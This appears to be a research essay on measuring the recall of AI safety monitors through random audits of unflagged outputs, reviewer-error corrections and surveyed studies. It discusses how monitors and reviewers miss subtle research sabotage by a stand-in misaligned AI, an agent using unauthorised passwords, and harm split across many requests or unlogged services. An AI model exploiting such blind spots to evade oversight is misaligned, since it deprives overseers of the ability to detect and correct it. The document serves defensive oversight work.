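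In simulations with rare events and few reviewed candidates, two common kinds of 90% interval contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. The paper proposes an interval based on the gamma distribution, which contained the true rate about 97% of the time but was up to three times as wide. To set the upper limit, the method adds one event to those reviewers found and gives it the largest weight in the sample. For the audit that found 75 failures, none of them in the low-score group, the interval is about 1,160 to 2,750, which is wide enough to reflect how little reviewers learned about that group.

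Waymo's reviewers sampled only what the algorithms had found, so they didn't audit unflagged outputs. The paper assumes that the algorithms, which were tuned to catch as much as possible, missed nothing, and it acknowledges that measuring what they miss would be very difficult and time-consuming. The same kind of intervals would suit an audit of unflagged outputs.

### Letting a stronger model read first

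A stronger language model could label many more outputs than people can. Pinterest already has a language model label its daily samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

When failures are rare, the danger is false alarms. Suppose the stronger model catches 90% of failures and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless outputs as failures. In World A, it would report about 1,000 missed failures among the 999,000 unflagged outputs. The team would conclude that its monitor's recall was 17%, when it was actually 100%.

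A standard correction uses the stronger model's own error rates. If it labels a share *q* of outputs as failures, catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless outputs, the true failure rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

But people have to label outputs to estimate *s* and *f*, and this can take more labels than measuring the failure rate directly. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to the multiple-choice questions. The correction would have saved human labels for only 6 of the 56 pairings of a judge with an answering model, and for no pairings on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly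 everything.

A better approach is to have people read everything the stronger model labels as a failure, plus a random sample of what it labels as harmless. Suppose the stronger model reads a random 100,000 unflagged outputs from World B, which contain about 180 failures. It labels about 262 of them as failures, and 162 of those are real. People then read all 262 and a random 4,738 of the outputs it labelled harmless, for a total of 5,000 reviews. The standard error is about 230, compared with 599 when people read 5,000 random outputs without the model's help. If the stronger model recognised none of the failures, the standard error would be about 600, almost the same as without its help.

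The sample of supposedly harmless outputs is essential. Without it, reviewers would read only what the stronger model flagged, which repeats flag-only review with a better monitor. Anthropic's check of its contractor chats lacked such a sample.

The sample also has to be drawn at random from the audit, rather than taken from a ready-made test set, because a model's errors can cluster. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with human ones on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku labelled 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" as toxic, but 51% of those that used it four or more times. Overall agreement with human labels didn't reveal this. Replies deeper in a conversation contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise as conversations went on, whereas human labels showed a slight fall. The standard correction,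 which assumes the same error rates for every comment, more than doubled the false rise. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same known probabilities as the sample itself.

Another approach uses an automated judge's confidence to decide which responses people read. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims to keep the share of unsafe responses that escape human review below a chosen limit. The share slightly exceeded that limit on one of two benchmarks. Unsafe responses made up 21% and 30% of those benchmarks, so even a small sample would contain plenty to learn from, unlike a sample of unflagged outputs from World B.

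Using a stronger model does little to reduce the number of outputs people must read to support a claim of high recall. If they read 4,738 of the outputs it called harmless and find no failures, then by the rule of three both models could still have missed up to about 630 failures that week.

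## What have reviews of unflagged cases found?

Most researchers who have checked unflagged cases have found failures among them, at rates ranging from about one in 39,000 to about one in seven. Much of the variation comes from how common the failures were to begin with. How researchers chose the cases also matters, because only some methods let them estimate the failure rate among all the cases the monitor passed.

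### Biopsies of men with normal test results

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. It offered participants a biopsy after seven years, whatever their test results, so it also provided evidence about men whose level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) was below the usual threshold for a biopsy.

*Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter* (Thompson, Pauler and colleagues, 2004) covers 2,950 men in the placebo group who had a biopsy even though their PSA had never risen above 4 ng/ml and their physical examinations had always been normal. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2% (95% interval about 14% to 17%).

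| Last PSA reading (ng/ml) | Men | Men with cancer | Cancer rate | Men with high-grade cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 486 | 32 | 6.6% | 4 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 791 | 80 | 10.1% | 8 |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 998 | 170 | 17.0% | 20 |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 482 | 115 | 23.9% | 22 |
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 193 | 52 | 26.9% | 13 |

The cancer rate rises with PSA, so the score is informative even below the threshold. But if doctors had examined only the men just below it, with readings of 3.1 to 4.0, they would have found 52 of the 449 cancers, or 12%. Most of the cancers were in men with readings of 2.0 or less, because far more men had readings in that range.

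These men weren't a random sample, because some participants declined the biopsy or left the trial. The 15.2% applies to those participants only if they had cancer as often as the men who accepted. But the trial offered biopsies even to men with a low PSA, who wouldn't be offered one in ordinary care. It had also admitted only men aged 55 or over with a PSA of 3 or less, so its result may not apply to other men.

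The size of the problem also depends on what counts as a miss. Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to be dangerous, and many low-grade cancers never cause harm. The test missed cancer of any grade in 15.2% of the men and high-grade cancer in 2.3%. Similarly, an AI team that counts every minor policy breach as a failure would get a much higher miss rate than one that counts only serious harm.

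### Small samples that researchers didn't draw at random

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked for insults, threats and coercion that users aimed at chatbots. They ran two monitors, a list of text patterns and OpenAI's moderation classifier, on about 1.5 million English messages from a public collection. At least one monitor flagged 4.96% of the messages, or about 74,000.

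The researchers also set aside 300 messages that neither monitor had flagged, and one researcher read the first 29. Four contained mistreatment, a rate of 13.8% (95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). At that rate, the 1.42 million unflagged messages would include about 196,000 misses. Even at the low end of the interval, they would include about 78,000, which is more than the monitors flagged.

But the 29 messages all came from three blocks of data in one part of the collection. Messages stored together may resemble each other, for example because the same user sent several of them. Survey statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*,

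1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases from each block and ρ measures how similar cases in the same block are. With about ten messages per block and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is about 1.9. The 29 messages would then be as informative as about 15 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 4% to 38%.

A wider interval still wouldn't account for differences between these three blocks and the rest of the collection. The order of the messages may matter too. In a separate sample of 223 messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged, 23% of the first 22 were aimed at the chatbot, compared with 8% of the whole sample. Zeng and colleagues conclude that chance is unlikely to explain this difference. At a minute each, reading the other 271 unflagged messages would have taken about four and a half hours and made the estimate much more useful.

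The four missed cases, none of which was an insult or a threat, show that the monitors fail to detect some kinds of mistreatment. Three were template prompts that asked for forbidden content or pressured the chatbot to play a role, and the fourth coerced the chatbot into explicit roleplay.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found that AI judges missed no errors in one group of unflagged cases and several in another. They changed a fact in a set of source documents and had language models answer questions from the altered versions. Three models then judged whether the answers contradicted the original documents. One of the judges, GPT-5.4, also labelled whether each answer repeated the planted error, this time using information about what had been changed.

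A person later reviewed 40 cases in which a judge hadn't flagged the answer:

- In 31 cases, the answer was labelled free of the planted error. The reviewer found no errors of any kind, so by the rule of three the miss rate could be as high as about 10%.
- In nine cases, the answer was labelled as repeating the planted error. The reviewer confirmed that the judge had missed an error in six of them.

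The 10% limit therefore covers only answers that GPT-5.4 had already labelled free of the planted error. In the main experiment, the judges left answers unflagged 1,110 times, and in 232 of those cases GPT-5.4 had labelled the answer as repeating the planted error. If two-thirds of the 232 were real misses, as in the nine cases reviewed, they would make up about 14% of all unflagged cases, which is above the 10% limit even without counting other errors.

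The 14% is only a rough illustration. The reviewer worked through a queue built to include unusual combinations of judge and answer, and Selvam and Ghosh say the review wasn't meant to estimate how common errors are. The planted errors also make failures far more frequent than in ordinary use.

### Weighting a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts

Researchers can learn more from a small review if they record how likely each case was to be selected. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this for "scanners", their term for monitors that look for faults in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test AI models. A benchmark is faulty if, for example, an agent can find the answer to a task in a file it wasn't meant to see.

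For each benchmark and type of flaw, they aimed to review 25 flagged transcripts and 25 unflagged ones. They weighted each reviewed transcript by how many transcripts it represented. The table gives the results for scanners that used GPT-5.4.

| Flaw | Transcripts scanned | Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Misses found | Recall without weights | Weighted recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
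| Agent can see the answer | 1,081 | 200 | 10 | 84% | 70% (58% to 84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 895 | 125 | 6 | 70% | 25% (13% to 51%) |
| Answer is easy to guess | 256 | 50 | 1 | 95% | 93% (80% to 100%) |
| Broken tools | 895 | 112 | 1 | 90% | 74% (42% to 100%) |

Weighting changes recall the most for unclear answer formats. Reviewers confirmed 14 flagged flaws and found six missed ones, for a raw recall of 14/20, or 70%. But they read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. The weighted recall is 25%, so each miss must have counted about seven times as much as each confirmed flag, on average.

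These estimates apply to all the transcripts the researchers scanned, because every group had some chance of review, but they aren't precise. Mohl and colleagues calculated that they would need about 100 confirmed flaws of each type for a useful estimate of recall, but they had between 10 and 62. The last two intervals extend to 100%, although recall can't be that high because reviewers found a miss in each group.

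The reviewers could also see the scanners' conclusions, which may have made them more likely to agree that an unflagged transcript was fine. If so, the true recall is lower. Results from an earlier set of transcripts, which people graded without seeing the scanners' output, are inconclusive. On that set, the GPT-5.4 scanners had lower recall for three of the four flaws, but the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanners had higher recall for all four.

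Counting a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it raised recall to 75% for visible answers and 61% for unclear formats, which still left many misses. The intervals were again wide, at 63% to 88% and 40% to 89%.

### Using labels that already exist

An existing record can sometimes serve as a label for every case. *Who Is the Regression About?* uses 35,618 LinkedIn job postings in which employers had filled in a field stating whether the job was remote. A language model separately labeled each posting from its text.

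According to the employers, 4,787 of the jobs were remote, and the model missed 2,637 of them, or 55%. It wrongly flagged only about 300 others, roughly one for every nine it missed. About 8% of the postings it left unflagged were remote. These figures have no sampling error because they cover every posting in the dataset.

But the employers' field contains mistakes. Of the postings that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, 86% were remote according to their own text, which leaves only about 40 false alarms. The field could also be wrong about some of the apparent misses, so the reliability of the 55% depends on how accurate the field is.

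The paper therefore adds an audit of both flagged and unflagged postings, divided into strata by how likely the model was to flag that type of job. An AI assistant read the sampled postings first, and the author made or reconciled every final decision. In the largest unflagged stratum, one sampled posting could represent 300, so one wrong decision there could change the estimated number of misses by as much as the total number of apparent false alarms.

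The audit's readers were not shown salaries because the paper aimed to measure the pay gap between remote and other jobs. When one person read postings with salaries visible, the verdicts varied with pay about three times as steeply as when salaries were hidden. The paper describes this difference as suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Searching five million crash reports

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) combines several of these methods to measure something much rarer, crashes involving a pregnant person, using Texas police reports. Crash databases have no field for pregnancy, but officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts. The researchers had 5,018,079 written accounts from 2017 to 2025.

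They first searched for words such as "trimester" and "unborn", and everyday terms such as "expecting" and "due date". This simple monitor flagged 6,840 reports, or 0.14%. They then used Jev, a language model that gives a probability for each answer instead of writing text, on all the flagged reports and a random tenth of the rest.

| | Reports | Read by the model | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
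| Flagged by the word search | 6,840 | All | A sample, weighted towards cases where the model was unsure |
| Unflagged | 5,011,239 | 499,306, chosen at random | Every report in the sample that the model marked as positive or borderline |

People checked 407 reports without seeing the model's answers. Two people independently read 229 of them and agreed on nearly all. A third person read the other 178, all from the unflagged sample, so some verdicts on possible misses depend on one reader.

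The model confirmed a pregnancy in 5,333 of the 6,840 flagged reports. From the human checks, the researchers estimated that within this group the model's sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 100.0%. They corrected the 5,333 for the model's errors, using the same formula as for a stronger model that reads first, and added an estimate of the pregnancies that the word search had missed:

total = corrected count among flagged reports + 5,011,239 × (confirmed misses in the sample / 499,306).

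The estimated total was 5,467, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The corrected count for the flagged reports is about 5,338, so the search missed about 130. That corresponds to about 13 confirmed misses in the sample, or one in every 39,000 unflagged reports. The search's recall was therefore about 98%, with a range of about 96% to 99% based on the exact Poisson interval for 13 misses.

Rafe and Das applied the error-rate correction only to the flagged reports. For the unflagged ones, people checked every apparent miss in the sample, because a false-positive rate of even 0.1% would create about 5,000 false cases, nearly as many as the real total.

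The researchers also saved work by reusing answers from an earlier project, in which the model had read the same unflagged reports and answered the same question alongside nine others. To check that the extra questions hadn't affected its answers, they asked the question on its own for 590 reports. The model's yes-or-no answer was the same every time.

The estimate's weak point is that it leaves out pregnancies that both the word search and the model missed. The model's 99.9% sensitivity was measured on reports that contained one of the search terms, and it might do worse on reports that describe a pregnancy in other words. If it caught only half of the pregnancies in those reports, the search would have missed about 260 pregnancies instead of 130, and its recall would still be about 95%. The recall would fall to 50% only if the model caught about 2% of the pregnancies in unflagged reports,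 which seems very unlikely given how well it does on flagged ones.

Human review alone would have been a poor substitute. At a minute per report, a person would need about 650 hours on average to find one miss. If reviewers read 1,000 random reports and found no misses, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 15,000 overall.

The 98% also covers only the pregnancies officers recorded. Rafe and Das estimate from birth statistics that the reports mention about 3% of the pregnant drivers involved in crashes, so reading more reports couldn't reveal the rest.

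### Finding new kinds of failure by clustering

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) designed Clio, an Anthropic system, to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks that nobody had thought to test for. A language model summarises each conversation, and software then groups similar summaries into clusters. The model gives each cluster a title and description, so analysts can look for worrying patterns without reading the conversations.

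Anthropic used Clio to look for patterns in what its safety classifiers wrongly flagged and wrongly passed. Analysts can colour Clio's map of clusters by classifier score, so a cluster with an alarming title but low scores would stand out. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse like this can be undetectable in any single conversation, so a monitor that scores conversations one at a time could pass all of them.

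These discoveries don't provide a miss rate. A cluster about spam reveals a type of misuse, but nobody has labelled each conversation in it as a failure or not. Analysts also investigate the clusters that look suspicious, so the failures they find don't represent the rest. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access had the same limitation.

Clio may also miss a failure that involves only one user, because its privacy rules discard clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Failures spread thinly across many topics could be hard to see too, since Clio groups conversations by what they have in common. A subtle error in working code would probably end up in an ordinary cluster about programming.

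Clustering is cheap, though. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49. On a synthetic set of 19,476 conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad topic 94% of the time. A team could have people review a random sample from each cluster, including the discarded ones, to estimate how common new problems are as well as find them.

### How the findings compare

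| Study | How researchers chose the unflagged cases | Failures found | Does it support an estimate for all unflagged cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate trial | Offered biopsies regardless of test results | 449 of 2,950 men | Yes, for men in the trial, if those without a biopsy were similar |
| Zeng and colleagues | Read the first 29 of 300, all from one part of the data | 4 of 29 messages | No |
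| Selvam and Ghosh | Targeted particular types of case | 0 of 31 and 6 of 9 cases | No |
| Mohl and colleagues | Sampled within each benchmark | 1 to 10 per flaw, from 50 to 200 transcripts | Yes, for the scanned transcripts, but imprecisely |
| *Who Is the Regression About?* | Compared every posting with the employer's field | 2,637 of about 33,000 postings | Yes, as far as the field is correct |
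| Rafe and Das | Had a model read a random tenth | About 13 of 499,306 reports | Yes, if the model overlooked few |

The word search for pregnancies had by far the lowest miss rate, partly because it was a good monitor but mostly because pregnancies were rare in the reports. Even if it had caught only half of the 5,467 pregnancies, its miss rate would have been about one in 1,800.

Several monitors had trouble with failures surrounded by ordinary material. The job-posting model missed 45% of remote jobs among the shortest fifth of postings but 63% among the longest, where a single phrase might be the only clue. The AI judges caught 85% of planted errors when the answer repeated only the altered fact, but 67% when it gave both the altered fact and the original. In the chatbot study, the missed cases were requests and roleplay without the hostile wording the monitors were built to catch. A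 team could therefore sample long or mixed outputs more heavily, provided it also sampled the others.

Missed cases can also differ from caught ones in ways that distort the conclusions. Among similar jobs, the remote postings the model missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. These misses made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% smaller than it was. About two-thirds of that error came from which postings the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

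The studies that don't support a population estimate can still be useful. Four misses among 29 messages are good evidence that the monitors need work, and the types of miss suggest where to start. But the Begg-Greenes correction can't be used to estimate the total number of misses from those four, because the 29 messages may not resemble the rest.

None of these studies estimated how much an AI developer's safety monitor misses in its own live traffic, and their rates vary too much to use as a substitute. In the running example, if 13.8% of unflagged outputs were failures, about 138,000 failures would be missed and recall would be 0.1%, but if one in 39,000 were, about 26 would be missed and recall would be 89%.

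## What can a random audit still miss?

A random audit gives every unflagged output on its list a chance of review, but reviewers can still judge those outputs incorrectly. When failures are rare, even a very low rate of reviewer error can change the estimated recall more than sampling variation does. The estimate also covers only the outputs on the list, and the sample will probably miss a single disastrous failure among them.

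### Reviewer error

In the World B audit, nine of the 5,000 outputs are missed failures. Suppose the reviewer recognises all nine but also wrongly labels 0.2% of the 4,991 harmless outputs as failures. These false positives, about ten in total, lower the estimated recall from 10% to 5%. If the reviewer instead mislabels no harmless outputs but overlooks half of the nine failures, the estimate rises to about 18%.

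| Audit of 5,000 outputs | Average number of failures reported | Estimated missed failures | Estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World B, no reviewer error | 9 | 1,800 | 10% | 10% |
| World B, 0.2% of harmless outputs called failures | 19 | 3,800 | 5% | 10% |
| World B, half of the failures overlooked | 4.5 | 900 | 18% | 10% |
| World A, 0.2% of harmless outputs called failures | 10 | 2,000 | 9% | 100% |

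In World A, reviewer error alone makes a perfect monitor look about as bad as the one in World B.

The table assumes that the count of 200 confirmed failures among the flagged outputs is correct. If reviewers overlook the same share of failures in both groups, the recall estimate doesn't change. For example, if they recognised only half the failures in each group, they would estimate recall at 100 / (100 + 900), which is still 10%. But unflagged failures are probably harder to recognise than flagged ones, so these errors are unlikely to cancel completely. Errors in the other direction, where reviewers mark harmless outputs as failures, don't cancel. An error rate of 0.2% would add one or two failures among the 800 harmless flagged outputs, but about 2,000 to the estimate for the unflagged ones.

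### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its reviewers err, it can estimate the true failure rate *p* with the formula given earlier for a stronger model's labels, known as the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here *q* is the share of outputs that reviewers report as failures, *s* is the share of failures they recognise, and *f* is the share of harmless outputs they call failures. In the second row of the table, *q* is 19 / 5,000, or 0.38%. With *f* at 0.2% and *s* at 100%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.18%.

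It is hard to measure *f* precisely enough. Suppose the team gives its reviewers 1,000 outputs that it knows are harmless, and they call two of them failures. The best estimate of *f* is 0.2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. Given the 19 reported failures, the estimated number of missed failures is about 3,600 if *f* is at the low end of that interval and below zero if *f* is at the high end.

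Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[Var(*q*) + *p*² Var(*s*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*f*)] / (*s* − *f*)².

When *p* is close to zero, the term for *s* is almost zero, while the term for *f* counts in full. With 1,000 test outputs, the standard error in this example is about 1,660 missed failures, nearly as large as the estimate of 1,800. Even if the team knew *f* exactly, the standard error would be 870 rather than 599, because the number of false finds varies by chance. Pinterest therefore bases the size of its validation sets on the number of harmless items they need.

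The formula gives a negative rate whenever *q* is below *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. The model in that study, which judged whether pairs of review items were similar, had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, about 18 times the failure rate in World B. The correction also becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If reviewers never report anything, *q*, *s* and *f* are all zero and the formula becomes 0 / 0.

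### Second readings

A quicker remedy for false finds is to have someone else re-read everything the first reviewer reported. In the example, that is 19 outputs, or about 19 minutes at the usual pace. An independent second reader would reject most of the ten false finds. Some might get through, because outputs that people wrongly judge to be bad are often close calls. When Pinterest's experts examine its labelling model's false positives, they usually find borderline material.

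Re-reading the reported failures won't find the ones the first reviewer overlooked. To find those, the team has to read the other 4,981 outputs again, which takes another 83 hours. If two reviewers each recognise half of the failures, independently of each other, and the team investigates anything that either reports, they will find three-quarters of the nine failures. Estimated recall would then be 13%, closer to the true 10%.

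At Pinterest, using the majority verdict of three people instead of one person's verdict raised recall by about three percentage points in each of two policy areas. It also lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 points in one area and 1.3 in the other. A single reviewer's false-positive rate in the first area must therefore have been at least 1.9%. At that rate, one reviewer would produce about 95 false finds in an audit of 5,000, although the test items may have been harder to judge than a random draw.

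Majority votes can also make things worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, and a majority of seven students missed even more. If each of three readers recognises a failure with probability *p*, a majority of them does so with probability

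*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

The students missed fewer cancerous cells when those cells were more common. Researchers have also found this *prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening. Failures in the World B audit are far rarer than 10%. Mixing the 1,000 flagged outputs into the queue raises the share of failures from 0.18% to about 3.5% and also hides the monitor's verdicts. Seeded failures would raise the share further.

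A field experiment by Epping and colleagues supports this approach. In it, 290 people labelled cell images on a platform, and 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. People missed fewer of these cancerous images when half of the images used for feedback were cancerous than when 20% were, but they raised more false alarms. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile for an audit team, because a second reader can quickly remove the false alarms.

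### How well people review AI outputs

These cell images weren't AI outputs, and studies of people checking AI-written text are few and small. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced physician left it in.

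Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, an overview of automated note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker, because it comes from a simulation. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a person who approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each one after that, until reliability reaches a minimum of 20%. With C set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from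 the assumed decline. The paper also reports only moderate agreement among three reviewers about which actions were risky, but these reviewers were personas played by a language model.

Reviewers who read 5,000 mostly harmless outputs could still get tired and miss failures. A team can measure this by seeding known failures throughout each shift and checking whether reviewers recognise fewer of them towards the end.

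### When people and monitors share a blind spot

Suppose the monitor catches all 200 failures that reviewers can recognise, and misses 1,800 acts of subtle sabotage that reviewers can't recognise either. An audit of 5,000 outputs would include about nine of the 1,800, and the reviewers would pass them all. If the team read 122,000 outputs, or even the whole log, it would find no missed failures and claim a recall of at least 90%, although the true figure is 10%.

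The Rogan-Gladen correction helps only if the team knows how often its reviewers recognise this kind of failure. A rate measured on blatant seeded failures would be far too high. Medical researchers have the same problem when the definitive examination is sometimes wrong. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, explain that the size and direction of the bias depend on whether the test and the examination tend to be wrong about the same patients. Most corrections assume that they don't. If reviewers tend to overlook the failures that the monitor missed, the audit will overstate the monitor's recall.

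Subtle sabotage of research is hard to detect even when auditors spend much more than a minute on each output. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human researcher stand in for a misaligned AI and produce 10 honest research projects and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each, and they could use AI assistance and run experiments. Their AUC was 0.59, not significantly better than guessing, and they fully identified a planted flaw only 17% of the time. At one cut-off, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. That gives *s* − *f* = 0.2, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would multiply any sampling error by five.

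One person planted all the flaws and already knew the honest results, which a real saboteur might not know. Shenoy and colleagues also think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

Adding reviewers with different weaknesses can reduce a shared blind spot. In the sabotage study, one AI model fully identified two flaws that no human had even partly identified, and people fully identified one that every AI had missed. But all the human and AI auditors together still failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 planted flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, whereas the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors. But Litvak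 didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when a team adds reviewers.

A team can also have specialists examine a small random part of the audit in depth. At 90 minutes each, 50 outputs would take 75 hours, almost as long as the whole original audit. If the specialists found no failures, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of unflagged outputs, or about 60,000, could still be failures. For research projects, Shenoy and colleagues suggest rerunning important experiments with small changes, since a corrupted result would have to remain plausible each time to go unnoticed.

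### Outputs that never reach the list

An output that nobody logged has a review probability of zero, however large the audit is. Suppose World B also includes 50,000 outputs that nobody monitored or stored. The number of missed failures could then be between 1,800 and 51,800, and recall could be between 0.4% and 10%. It would be risky to assume these outputs fail as often as the rest, because someone planning to misuse a model has a reason to choose a service that keeps no records.

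Some companies might let a monitor score private traffic but store only the outputs it flags. Later reviews could then cover only flagged outputs, because the rest would be gone. If the privacy terms allow it, the company can draw its random sample before deleting anything. Otherwise, it can at least publish the share of traffic that its estimate leaves out.

Logs can also have accidental gaps. At Anthropic, one setting turned off both the classifiers and logging for contractors' chats. A team could look for such gaps by comparing the number of logged outputs with a count from an independent source, such as billing records.

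A complete log can still lack the information reviewers need. For example, the crash reports that Rafe and Das studied mentioned few of the pregnant drivers. Similarly, if a log records an agent's messages but not the commands it ran, reviewers may be unable to tell that it deleted a file.

### Harm spread over many outputs

Reviewers can also miss a failure because they see only part of it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Someone who read only the agent's last reply might see nothing wrong.

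The agent's automated quality check failed none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. This is weak evidence that the language model doing the checking couldn't detect them, because the software didn't use the model's notes and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a possible bug in 125. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that the model did worst on defects that could be recognised only by comparing several turns.

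Reviewing whole conversations would solve this problem, but it could still miss harm that is spread over several conversations. Suppose a user splits a harmful project into ten requests, each harmless by itself, and a reviewer would recognise the project from any two of them. An audit that reads 0.5% of outputs has about a 0.1% chance of drawing two or more of the ten.

The team could instead draw accounts at random and read everything each one produced that week. If accounts average ten outputs each, 500 accounts take as long to read as 5,000 separate outputs, and the chance of seeing the whole project rises to about 0.5%. Outputs from one account tend to resemble each other, so the estimate of the overall failure rate will be less precise. The same approach works for groups of agents that share a task, but a person who spreads requests over many accounts could still escape notice.

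### Estimates that go out of date

An audit measures the failure rate for one period, and the rate may change when the developer updates the model or people use it for something new. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its AI agents rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. An audit in February would have included very little agent-led work.

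Small audits are slow to reveal such changes. With 5,000 reviews a week in World B, missed failures would have to nearly triple for a comparison of two weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, but it uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, most of them produced by a language model.

The reviewers' standards can change as well. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily fluctuations come less from sampling error than from inconsistent decisions and shifts in topic. Collecting more labels doesn't make reviewers' decisions more consistent. Pinterest records which policy version each label followed and periodically relabels old items to keep results comparable. An AI team could do the same, and start a new estimate after each model update instead of averaging across updates.

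### Rare catastrophes

If one of a year's 52 million outputs is catastrophic and the monitor doesn't flag it, a team that audits 5,000 outputs a week has about a 0.5% chance of reading it. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read 95% of unflagged outputs, which would take nearly 16,000 hours a week. Even then, they would read it after the agent had acted, perhaps too late to prevent the harm.

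Recall doesn't reveal this, because it counts every failure equally. A monitor that catches 200 minor failures and misses one catastrophe has a recall of 99.5%. Sampling more heavily from the most dangerous settings, such as agents that can change live systems, improves the odds that a single event appears in the sample, but doesn't make it likely.

Defenders of random audits can reply that audits are for measuring rates, and that other methods suit single events better. If a disaster would leave a recognisable trace, software can search the whole log for it, as Anthropic did when it searched for signs of internet access. A company can also prevent some disasters by denying agents the access needed to cause them. Requiring a person's approval for dangerous actions is less dependable, because a tired reviewer may approve one. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume of AI work already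 pushes reviewers towards rubber-stamping.

This reply seems right, but a search finds only what someone thought to look for, and the team can use an audit to get ideas about where to look. If one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts shows an agent trying to use a password it wasn't given, an audit of 5,000 unflagged transcripts will contain about five of these attempts. The team can then search the whole log for attempts that succeeded and change those passwords.
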